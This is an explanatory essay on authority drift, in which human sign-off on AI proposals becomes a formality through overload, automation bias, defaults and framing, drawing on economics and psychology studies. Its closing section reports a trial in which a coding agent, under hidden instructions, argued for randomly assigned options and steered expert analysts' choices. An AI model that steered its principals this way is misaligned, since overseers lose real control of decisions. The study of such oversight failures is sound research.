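# How Decision Authority Shifts from Human Approvers to AI Proposers

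## Formal approval and actual control of a decision

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prepare decisions that a person must approve before they take effect. A bank's model recommends whether to lend, a hospital's software suggests a diagnosis, or a coding agent drafts a change to a program, and an employee, doctor or engineer accepts or rejects the result. The approval step is meant to keep a person in charge, but it does not always do so. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have all studied how someone can have the right to make a decision without controlling what is decided.

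A loan officer might work with a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default from their income, credit history and reason for borrowing, then recommends approval or denial. The model is the *proposer*, the AI system that puts something forward for consent. The officer is the *approver*, the person whose consent the proposal formally needs. She weighs the recommendation against anything unusual, such as a recent change of job, and accepts or overrides it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) presents this arrangement as the safeguard for a high-risk lending system because the officer has final authority.

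Now suppose she has sixty files to clear by closing time, sees only the model's summaries, and has signed every recommendation for months. If she would have signed the opposite recommendations just as readily, she is *rubber-stamping*, meaning that her approval doesn't depend on what is proposed or whether it is right. The model's recommendations then determine who gets a loan, even though every loan still requires her signature.

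Workplaces differ in how much control people keep over decisions made with AI. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems at work. A radiologist reported that doctors still made the final call. A recruiting director said that his team formally made the choice but usually followed the AI's recommendation unless somebody had a very strong reason to object. Bank staff had no sign-off at all. Automated underwriting systems issued the approvals and denials, and the staff had to explain them to customers. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common each arrangement is, but all three could be described as having a human involved.

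### The steps of a decision

A decision has several steps, and treating it as a single event causes part of the confusion. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) identified four: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argued that large companies whose managers do not own them survive partly because they give management and control of the same decision to different people, so that nobody both launches a project and judges it.

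Human approval of AI proposals borrows this design. For AI systems it helps to cut initiation more finely, since raising a question, listing the possible answers and recommending one of them are separate sources of influence. In the loan office the steps might fall out like this:

| Step | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Selecting which applications need a decision now | AI system |
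| Listing options | Setting out the possible outcomes | AI system |
| Recommending | Picking one outcome and giving reasons | AI system |
| Ratifying | Signing or refusing | Loan officer |
| Carrying out | Releasing the money or sending the refusal | Bank's software |
| Monitoring | Comparing later defaults with the predictions | Risk department, or nobody |

The officer is responsible for only one of the six steps. She has only part of what Fama and Jensen meant by control, because she does not do the monitoring. An approver who never learns how past loans turned out has little chance of learning when to distrust the model.

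Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives are considered can shape a decision without any right of final approval. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) traces this influence to an even earlier step, when a system adopts a measurable proxy for need, merit or creditworthiness. If the model offers only "approve" and "deny", a loan officer may catch every bad recommendation and still never make the smaller, guaranteed loan that would have suited the applicant.

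Leaving the officer only the ratifying step works so long as ratification is a real check. Fama and Jensen argued that organisations save money by leaving initiation to whoever has the relevant detailed knowledge, and a credit model may well have more of it than the officer does.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over which option the organisation chooses, whoever holds that right. For instance, shareholders formally control a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

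Aghion and Tirole use a mathematical model to explain how control of a decision depends on information. A subordinate studies a set of possible projects and recommends one, and the superior decides how much effort to spend learning about the projects herself. If she becomes well informed, she picks the project she prefers, so her formal authority is real. If she doesn't, overruling the subordinate means choosing blind, which could easily leave her with a worse project. She therefore approves the recommendation if their interests are similar enough, and the subordinate has real authority without formal authority. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that lead to this. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who get involved only once the thesis is finished and usually have to accept it.

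An uninformed approver who rubber-stamps an AI's proposals may be acting sensibly given what she knows, rather than being lazy. Even so, an overloaded approver endorses many proposals that she would have rejected on a closer look. The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate slants his advice towards his own career and comfort, whereas a credit model has no career. Its recommendations can still diverge from what the loan officer would want if its developers trained it to predict defaults and the bank also cares about, for example, keeping long-standing customers.

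*Authority drift* occurs when real authority moves from approver to proposer while formal authority stays where it was. Research on workplace AI has paid fairly little attention to this. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplace technology and found that 14 dealt directly with who holds decision authority, compared with 87 on psychological and social effects. The terms are also easy to confuse. Espinal Maya associates an AI system's superior information with formal authority, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model, knowing more confers real authority but not formal authority.

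### The counterfactual test

Formal authority does not change during drift, so neither an organisation chart nor a signature requirement will reveal it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "gate", whose consent the process needs before it can produce a decision, from a human "switch", who can step in to stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, but Baum and Laux note that a person who must click "approve" on every case can do so without any judgement, and then provides no real oversight even though every decision requires their click. An attentive person acting as a switch may protect people better.

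A more useful test keeps the case fixed and varies the proposal. It has two questions:

- Would the outcome have differed had the AI proposed otherwise?
- Would the approver have stopped a wrong proposal?

Two loan officers who each signed a model's last hundred recommendations have identical records, even if only the first still has real authority over the decision. The first officer reads each application and forms a view before checking the recommendation, while the second reads the recommendation and signs. If the recommendations on ten sound applications were switched from approval to rejection, the first officer would send most of those recommendations back, and the second would turn down ten people who should have had loans.

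Both questions are necessary. A "yes" to the first does not mean the approver is at fault, because good advice is supposed to change outcomes. If the model finds an undisclosed debt, a careful officer should decide differently. The second question separates an approver who responds to evidence from one who responds to whatever the screen shows. But an officer who refuses proposals at random will also stop some wrong ones by luck, so refusals count as useful control only if they fall on wrong proposals more often than on right ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides by human lenders are either no better than random or systematically favour applicants from already advantaged groups.

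A low refusal rate therefore proves little about who controls a decision. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, observe that when reviewers pass most outputs unchanged, the cause may be a strong model or a ceremonial review. A forum post about human organisations, *rubber stamp errors*, distinguishes a "powerless" rubber stamp, who has lost control to the agent, from a "powerful" one, who never refuses because the agent knows she could and brings her only what she would accept. An approver could have similar power over an AI system if past refusals feed back into its training or instructions. If they do not, her ability to refuse does not by itself affect what the system proposes, and she has to catch the errors herself.

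### What an approver needs

Several recent works try to say what makes an approval more than a formality, and their lists overlap heavily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Kasneci and Kasneci add organisational protection for the reviewer. Put together, and applied to the loan officer, the conditions are these:

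- Information independent of the proposer. An officer who sees only the model's summary can check whether it hangs together. She cannot check whether it is true.
- Time to use that information. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions.
- Competence to recognise an error in this kind of case.
- Power to refuse, which in practice includes power to ask for further checks or pass the case upwards. Two bank managers in the interviews by Lee and colleagues knew of bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters, where they thought the system had missed the point, and it gave them few ways to register an exception.
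- No penalty for refusing. The recruiting director said that once the AI's recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. They describe a clinician who has overseen an intensive-care warning system for so long that its predictions have changed her own sense of which patients are in danger. Even with every chart in front of her, she may still judge patients by the system's categories, including when she overrides it.

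*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which an effective overseer needs causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The last two are easy to overlook. For example, an officer whose bonus depends on how many files they close could have the information, time and power to refuse a proposal but little desire to do so.

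These lists rest on argument and on synthesis of earlier research. Nobody has tested the five conditions separately to see which matter most. The lists do not require the approver to understand everything. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) holds that making an executive reconstruct every operation of a model would be neither feasible nor necessarily informative. She needs to see the relevant uncertainty and have an effective chance to alter, limit or refuse the action. More explanation from the proposer is a poor substitute, since according to Zheng and colleagues, explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI systems.

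An approval that fails these conditions can do harm beyond letting errors through. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites empirical work by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can lend legitimacy to decisions that the person did not substantively control. The approver then takes on blame without gaining any more say in the decision.

### Drift and open delegation

An organisation may also hand decisions to an AI system on purpose, which is different from drift whether or not the choice is wise. For example, a bank might let software approve small loans outright, write the rule down and take responsibility for the results. The bank has then moved formal authority along with real authority.

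In one intermediate arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without prior approval. The superior can halt the activity later, but at a cost, so she intervenes only when the stakes justify it. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) models a subtler arrangement, in which the boss keeps the formal right to decide but promises to ratify whatever the subordinate proposes. She could break the promise at any time, but keeps it to protect her reputation for not interfering.

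From outside, informal delegation looks the same as rubber-stamping because the boss signs everything. But a boss who delegates knows what authority she has given away and chose to give it. When authority drifts, nobody makes that choice, and a recommendation becomes operational by default. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* counts this default among the ways authorisation fails.

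Some real cases, such as the recruiting director's, are hard to classify as delegation or drift. The employer had deliberately adopted the tool and expected staff to start from its recommendation, which looks like delegation. But it also left the choice formally with the team, which looks like the setting for drift. A single interview cannot show which it was, because drift is a change over time and identifying it requires comparison with an earlier point.

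### Automation bias

Authority can shift from approver to proposer through *automation bias*, a well-studied tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer denies a sound loan on a model's recommendation. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

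*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a 1990s experiment in which 80 students tracked a target, reported waypoints and watched gauges in a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

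Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. On average they underestimated its reliability, putting it at around 81 per cent when it was actually 94, but they still made errors by following it, even with accurate gauges in view. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" misdescribes the causes of such errors and steers organisations towards remedies, such as more training, that address only some of those causes.

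The participants were students using a joystick, not professionals who could lose a licence, and the aid was primitive by present standards. However, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports similar errors among doctors using a modern language model, a system that generates text. In a randomised trial, wrong advice from the model swayed their diagnostic reasoning.

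Automation bias and rubber-stamping overlap but are not the same. An officer may sign everything because she fears her manager, even though she knows the model's flaws. Omission errors can also occur when there is nothing to sign. Suppose that the bank's software also flags suspicious accounts for her to investigate. If it fails to flag an account, she never sees it, and no approval record will contain the mistake. The counterfactual test still applies. If she would have investigated the account after a flag but did nothing without one, the missing flag determined the outcome.

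## Why approvers check less when proposals are usually right

Checking a proposal takes time, and it changes the outcome only when the proposal is wrong. A loan officer whose credit model is wrong on one file in three will often find something to correct. If the model improves until it is wrong on one file in fifty, she can read carefully all morning and change nothing. She will probably start reading less carefully, partly because checking now catches fewer errors for the time it takes, and partly because people are bad at watching for things that seldom happen.

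### The incentive to check

Aghion and Tirole give the economic reason an exact form. Put the loan officer in the place of their superior and the AI system in the place of the subordinate. Four quantities matter:

- *B* is what the best available option is worth to the approver.
- *E* is the probability that she becomes fully informed about the options. She chooses *E* herself, at a cost *g(E)* that climbs more and more steeply.
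- *e* is the probability that the proposer becomes informed and so has something to recommend.
- *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is how far their interests agree. The option the proposer prefers is worth *αB* to the approver on average.

With probability *E* the approver is informed and takes her best option, worth *B*. Otherwise she signs whatever proposal there is. Her expected payoff is

*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*

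More checking is worth her while until the next bit of it costs as much as it brings in. Setting the derivative with respect to *E* to zero gives

*(1 − αe)B = g′(E)*

The left-hand side is what the approver gains by being informed instead of approving blindly. Blind approval would already give her *αeB*, so only the remainder justifies the effort of checking. When the proposer improves (a higher *e*) or its aims come closer to hers (a higher *α*), that remainder shrinks and she checks less.

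If the cost function is *g(E) = BE²/2*, then *g′(E) = BE* and the condition becomes *E = 1 − αe*. The proposer has real authority when it is informed and the approver is not, which happens with probability *(1 − E)e*. If *α* = 0.9 and the proposer improves from *e* = 0.5 to *e* = 0.95, *E* falls from 0.55 to 0.145 and the probability that the proposer has real authority rises from 0.225 to about 0.81.

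| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's checking, *E* | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Proposer's real authority, *(1 − E)e* | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Approver's expected payoff | 0.60*B* | 0.87*B* |

The proposer goes from settling under a quarter of decisions to settling about four-fifths. Authority drifts to the proposer even though no one makes a mistake, and the approver ends up better off. The inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

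Overload also reduces checking. When one superior oversees *m* similar subordinates, the condition becomes *(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)*, and with the cost function above, *E = (1 − αe)/m*. An officer who handles five such queues instead of one would cut her checking on each from 0.145 to 0.029.

When a boss interferes less, a human subordinate works harder because his ideas are more likely to survive, which partly compensates for the boss's loss of control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that firms do best when their managers are somewhat overloaded. A credit model doesn't work harder when the loan officer stops reading its output, so an organisation that uses the same arrangement to approve AI proposals loses control without gaining the extra effort.

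The equations above also assume that approver and proposer investigate at the same time. With AI output, the proposal usually arrives first, and the approver then decides whether to look into it. Aghion and Tirole note that *E* then no longer depends on *e*, because the approver already has a proposal. The gain from checking is *(1 − α)B*, and the same cost function gives *E = 1 − α*. For a system that recommends something on every file, better accuracy is probably best understood as a higher *α*, meaning that its typical proposal is worth more to the approver. Raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.9 then cuts *E* from 0.5 to 0.1, so approvers still check less when proposals are better, though for a slightly different reason. In their treatment of urgent decisions, where delay costs money, the superior signs without checking at all if *α* is high enough.

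### When the approver's estimate is wrong

On this account, checking less does harm when the approver overestimates *α* or *e*. Suppose the officer believes that *α* is 0.9, but the true figure is 0.5 because the bank has changed its lending aims since the developers trained the model. With *e* at 0.95 and both sides investigating at once, she sets *E* at 0.145 when she should set it at 0.525. She expects a payoff of 0.87*B* and gets 0.54*B*. Setting *E* correctly would have raised her payoff only to 0.61*B*, so most of the shortfall comes from bad proposals, and the other 0.07*B* comes from relying on an outdated estimate.

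AI systems make it easy to overestimate *e*, the probability that the proposer is informed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, because some of the options would be disastrous for him too. Many AI systems don't indicate when they lack information. A credit model can issue a recommendation on every file, including those from kinds of applicants that were rare in its training data, so the loan officer never gets a file without a recommendation that could help her estimate *e*.

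What an officer learns about the recommendations also depends on how many she checks. Suppose ten of every hundred are wrong. She will find five or six errors if she investigates 55 files, but only one or two if she investigates 14 or 15. If she goes by how many errors she has found lately and forgets how few files she opened, the recommendations will seem to have improved, giving her a reason to open even fewer. This loop is an inference from the model, and none of the experiments below tested it directly.

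### Attention

Laboratory work on automation began by testing whether people who monitor a reliable machine notice when it fails. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions the routine missed than people whose automation varied. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed these malfunctions very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

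This only partly supports the economic account. The study compared steady automation with changing automation, not good with bad, and the steady group included people whose routine consistently performed badly. An approver may relax because a system has become predictable, without concluding that it is good. The result from the single-task condition also points to competing demands on attention more than to a settled judgement about the machine.

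*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) summarises its flight experiment as showing that people without an automated aid outperformed people with one. This appears to be the experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, in which aided students missed events that the aid failed to announce and followed most of its wrong instructions. Unaided students did better on the events where the aid failed. But on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, aided students responded correctly to about 83 and unaided students to about 72, so the aided group had the higher total.

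Some details of that experiment are hard to reconcile with the idea that approvers save effort on purpose. The students with the aid tracked the target no better than the unaided students, though they should have done better if the aid had freed their attention. They also rated the session as equally difficult and reported as much effort. Overestimating *e* cannot explain their errors either, since they underestimated the aid.

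Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) offered an explanation based on attention. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes their view that complacency (poor monitoring of a trusted system) and automation bias share the same underlying processes of attention and decision-making. Under a heavy workload, people shift their attention from what the machine is handling to what they must do by hand. They then miss the machine's failures or notice contrary evidence too late.

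Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants, and compared them with earlier reviews. One of those, by Lyell and Coiera (2017), qualifies the 1993 result. They found automation bias in people with a single task too, and tied it more closely to mental load than to doing several tasks at once. The harder it is to verify that the automation is right, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. Reading a gauge takes a second, but a loan officer with only one task may need two phone calls and a day's wait to verify an applicant's income. Lyell and Coiera also noted that higher accuracy can itself increase the bias by strengthening trust.

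In visual search studies, people looking for a target in a long series of images, such as a weapon in luggage X-rays, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. After many images without a target, "nothing here" becomes a good guess, and people stop searching sooner. This effect doesn't depend on trust in a machine. As an AI proposer improves, its errors also become rarer, so approvers may miss a larger share of them.

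The effect on an organisation depends on two numbers that are easy to confuse: how many errors get through, and the *catch rate*, which is the share of wrong proposals that the approver rejects or corrects. If a bank's model gets 100 of 1,000 loan files wrong and the officer catches 80 per cent of the errors, 20 bad decisions go out. If the model improves until it gets only 10 wrong and the officer's catch rate drops to 40 per cent, 6 bad decisions go out. The bank is better off even though the officer is worse at her job. But if the economy turns and the model again gets 100 wrong before the officer's habits recover, 60 bad decisions go out, three times as many as at first.

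### Whether deference follows quality

A well-calibrated approver would follow good advice more often than bad. Several recent experiments have tested whether people do this. The results were discouraging, though participants did not all err in the same direction.

The largest experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, came from the European Commission's research service. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Some professionals decided alone. Others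 saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, according to *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the EU Policy Lab, the Commission unit that ran the project. They were largely indifferent to both. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. In an earlier summary (2024), the EU Policy Lab wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Most would have earned more by following either system every time, but the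 professionals earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues diagnosed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. A small effect on each decision, always in the same direction, was enough to change the treatment of a whole group. Approvers who mostly ignore a system can therefore still pass on its bias, and a low *follow rate*, the share of decisions that match the proposal, does not show that the proposals had no effect. The simulated hiring was very different from real recruitment, though, because the job was five minutes of sums.

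Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of labelling a proposal as AI-generated. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for half the teachers, making the proposal too harsh, and 2 for the rest, making it too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether teachers were told the proposed mark came from a colleague or an AI system.

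When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average about 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the gap under the human label. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Both proposals were wrong by three points, so deference to the AI depended on the direction of the error, not its size. This deference also seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups were uncertain.

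The reason harshness would help an AI is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see strict marking as a sign of competence. In their statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's competence account for about 73 per cent of the effect. But teachers in both scenarios rated human graders as more competent than AI ones, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so the ratings may partly justify decisions they had already made.

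The result for marks proposed by colleagues is perhaps more worrying. Even with the correct answers in front of them, teachers correcting a colleague's harsh mark still ended up almost half as far from the fair mark as the colleague had been. Much of what looks like deference to AI may be deference to any number already on the page.

Participants in a Zurich study had a similar difficulty with errors of different sizes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people, mostly students, short profiles of 20 American pupils and asked them to predict how each had ranked in a national maths test. Participants could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose human recommendations that never differed from the model's by more than two percentiles. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and others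 could adjust it first.

Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so in 63 per cent of cases, but their adjustments did not help. Their final predictions missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not adjust them. They were also slightly less likely to adjust the worst recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, than the better ones (60 per cent compared with 64). When they did adjust the worst ones, they changed them by less (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3).

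Participants adjusted the model's recommendations as often as the human ones, but by slightly less. In a summary on an Oxford law blog, Sele and Chugunova write that participants were less likely to adjust the algorithm's recommendations, which overstates what the paper's data show.

The result on large errors probably reflects a lack of information rather than laziness. The participants saw only the profile that the model used. The model's largest errors presumably concerned pupils whose results did not match their profiles, and an approver who sees only the profile cannot spot those errors. Checking more carefully would not have helped, but a teacher's report on each pupil might have.

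The closest thing to a direct test of Aghion and Tirole's incentive is an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, much as Aghion and Tirole's model implies, but they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers said they had separated two possible causes: underestimating the AI's accuracy and overestimating the accuracy of one's own information. Overconfidence in one's own information accounted for most of the underweighting. The same person can therefore check less because of the AI and still rely on it too little, so measures of checking and measures of agreement do not have to move together.

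### When people turn against the machine

The best-known objection to claims of growing deference is that people also abandon algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. According to Sele and Chugunova's summary of their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it was better than the human alternative. They seemed more willing to forgive a person's mistakes. If aversion were the normal response, authority would start returning to the approver as soon as the system made a mistake.

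But aversion depended on feedback. Participants who had not seen how the algorithm performed were either indifferent to its advice or preferred it. Sele and Chugunova's participants also received no feedback. They read in the instructions that the model missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but when they could not adjust the result, they still chose the model over an equally accurate person in 66 per cent of cases. Reading about a system's errors evidently does not have the same effect as seeing them happen. Romeo and Conti likewise report that failures, especially the first, can badly damage trust.

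When participants could adjust the algorithm's recommendation, the share who chose to use it also rose by 7 percentage points. They felt more confident in the predictions, even though these were, if anything, slightly worse. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found in 2018 that people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Keeping formal authority can therefore speed up the transfer of real authority to the algorithm, because people accept more from a system they believe they can correct.

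Whether errors are visible explains much of the apparent conflict between complacency and aversion. In the flight simulations, participants could detect failures only by checking for them, and they stopped checking. In the 2015 experiments, participants saw the algorithm's mistakes and stopped using it. Offices that approve AI proposals are mostly closer to the flight simulations. A bank learns about a bad loan when the borrower defaults a year or two later, and it never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that without feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, they could not judge either. A scandal or a conspicuous failure could quickly turn complacency into aversion, and the approver might then reject good proposals along with bad ones.

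Whether approvers have an opinion of their own also matters. The Commission's professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred before they saw any grades, and the fact-checkers thought highly of their own information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The flight students, by contrast, had no prior opinion about the gauges that an aid could contradict. Complacency therefore seems most likely when the work feels like monitoring, checking is slow, and other tasks compete for attention, while resistance seems most likely when people regard the judgement as theirs. These conclusions come from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and nobody has varied all the conditions within one study.

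An approver who starts in the second situation might well end up in the first. A new loan officer has opinions about every applicant, and after two years of signing recommendations she may have few left. That would be authority drift, but the experiments above cannot show it because hardly any followed people for long enough. Goulas and colleagues collected a single mark from each teacher. The Commission's professionals made 12 choices and the Zurich participants made 20 predictions, both without feedback on how they had done. The experiment in Skitka's report lasted a little over an hour, not counting practice and breaks. Only Parasuraman and colleagues traced a change in the same people as it happened, over two hours in total. The effect took about 20 minutes to appear, which suggests that drift could be quick, but two hours is too short to show whether it continues, levels off or reverses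 over months of real work.

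## How the AI's framing and arguments settle a choice

A loan officer who reads every file closely can still lose control of the outcome, because the AI system may have narrowed the options, made one of them the starting point, written the case for it and done the paperwork before she sees the recommendation. She can weigh all of that carefully and still choose the option the system favored. Looking for mistakes may not protect her either, because the proposal may not contain any.

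### Options, defaults and finished work

A credit model limits a loan officer to the options it lists. An AI agent, which plans and carries out long tasks by itself, has broader influence over the user's choices because it also decides which questions to raise. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, explains that an agent keeps running into situations its plan did not cover. It can resolve some by looking up the answer, but others depend on what the user wants, and it has to tell the two apart. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. But if an agent mistakes a question of preference for a question of fact, it answers the question itself instead of letting the user decide.

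Approving a whole plan can settle dozens of choices at once, and if most of the plan is good, a user may let through a step they would have refused on its own. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "Plan Mode" in which it sets out everything it intends to do, and the user reviews, edits and approves the plan before work starts. Anthropic introduced this partly because people tune out repeated requests for permission. It also finds that users most want to judge the overall strategy.

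A default is what happens if the approver does nothing. If the bank's software sends out each recommendation at six o'clock unless the officer objects, the model decides every file she doesn't reach.

Finished work has a similar effect, even when the officer reaches every file. Suppose the recommended loan is worth *v*₁ to the bank, another arrangement is worth *v*₂, and setting up the other arrangement takes extra staff time worth *c*. The officer should choose the other arrangement only if *v*₂ − *v*₁ > *c*. If the software has already filled in the forms for the loan it recommends, *c* might be the value of forty minutes of her time. She is then right to approve the recommended loan whenever the alternative is only slightly better, and she does. Over a year, though, the software settles most of the close cases by filling in the forms for the loans it recommends.

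An agent that can redo its work on request makes *c* much smaller, so any influence it still has must come mostly from what it tells the approver.

### A trial with a hidden coin flip

A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 comes close to that situation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to test the assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

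Each analyst spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code. They were evaluating an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative, where about 40 per cent of members had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it, and it was looking for a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. It had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts therefore had four analytical decisions to make before they reached a recommendation, each with two defensible options:

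| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time in enrolled farms and other farms | Compare enrolled farms with others, adjusting for their differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
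| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

None of the analytical decisions had a single right answer. For example, if the advisers persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare could rise while yield per dollar fell. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an account of the trial by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. A change of that size was enough to push the estimate across the board's threshold.

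For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not alter the data, and switch if the data clearly supported the other one. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. Because the agent's preference was assigned by chance, a large difference in choices between analysts whose agents favoured different options had to come from the agent.

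The analysts chose the agent's side in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects to estimate. In the table, *p* is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the agent's lean made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

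| Effect of the agent's lean on | Percentage points | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switching after taking a side | +53 | below 0.001 |

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and uncertain effect, but the agent had already influenced the estimate on which the recommendation was based. An analyst who had estimated a gain of 6 per cent, for a board that wanted 3 or 4, had little left to decide. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who checked only the final sign-off would have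 been checking the step where the agent's direct influence was weakest.

Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent opposed it, although earlier experiments suggested that people resist advice when they already have an opinion. That figure probably rests on a small number of decisions, because the agent usually gave its view first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade publication's report on the paper, puts the share of decisions in which it did so at 77 per cent.

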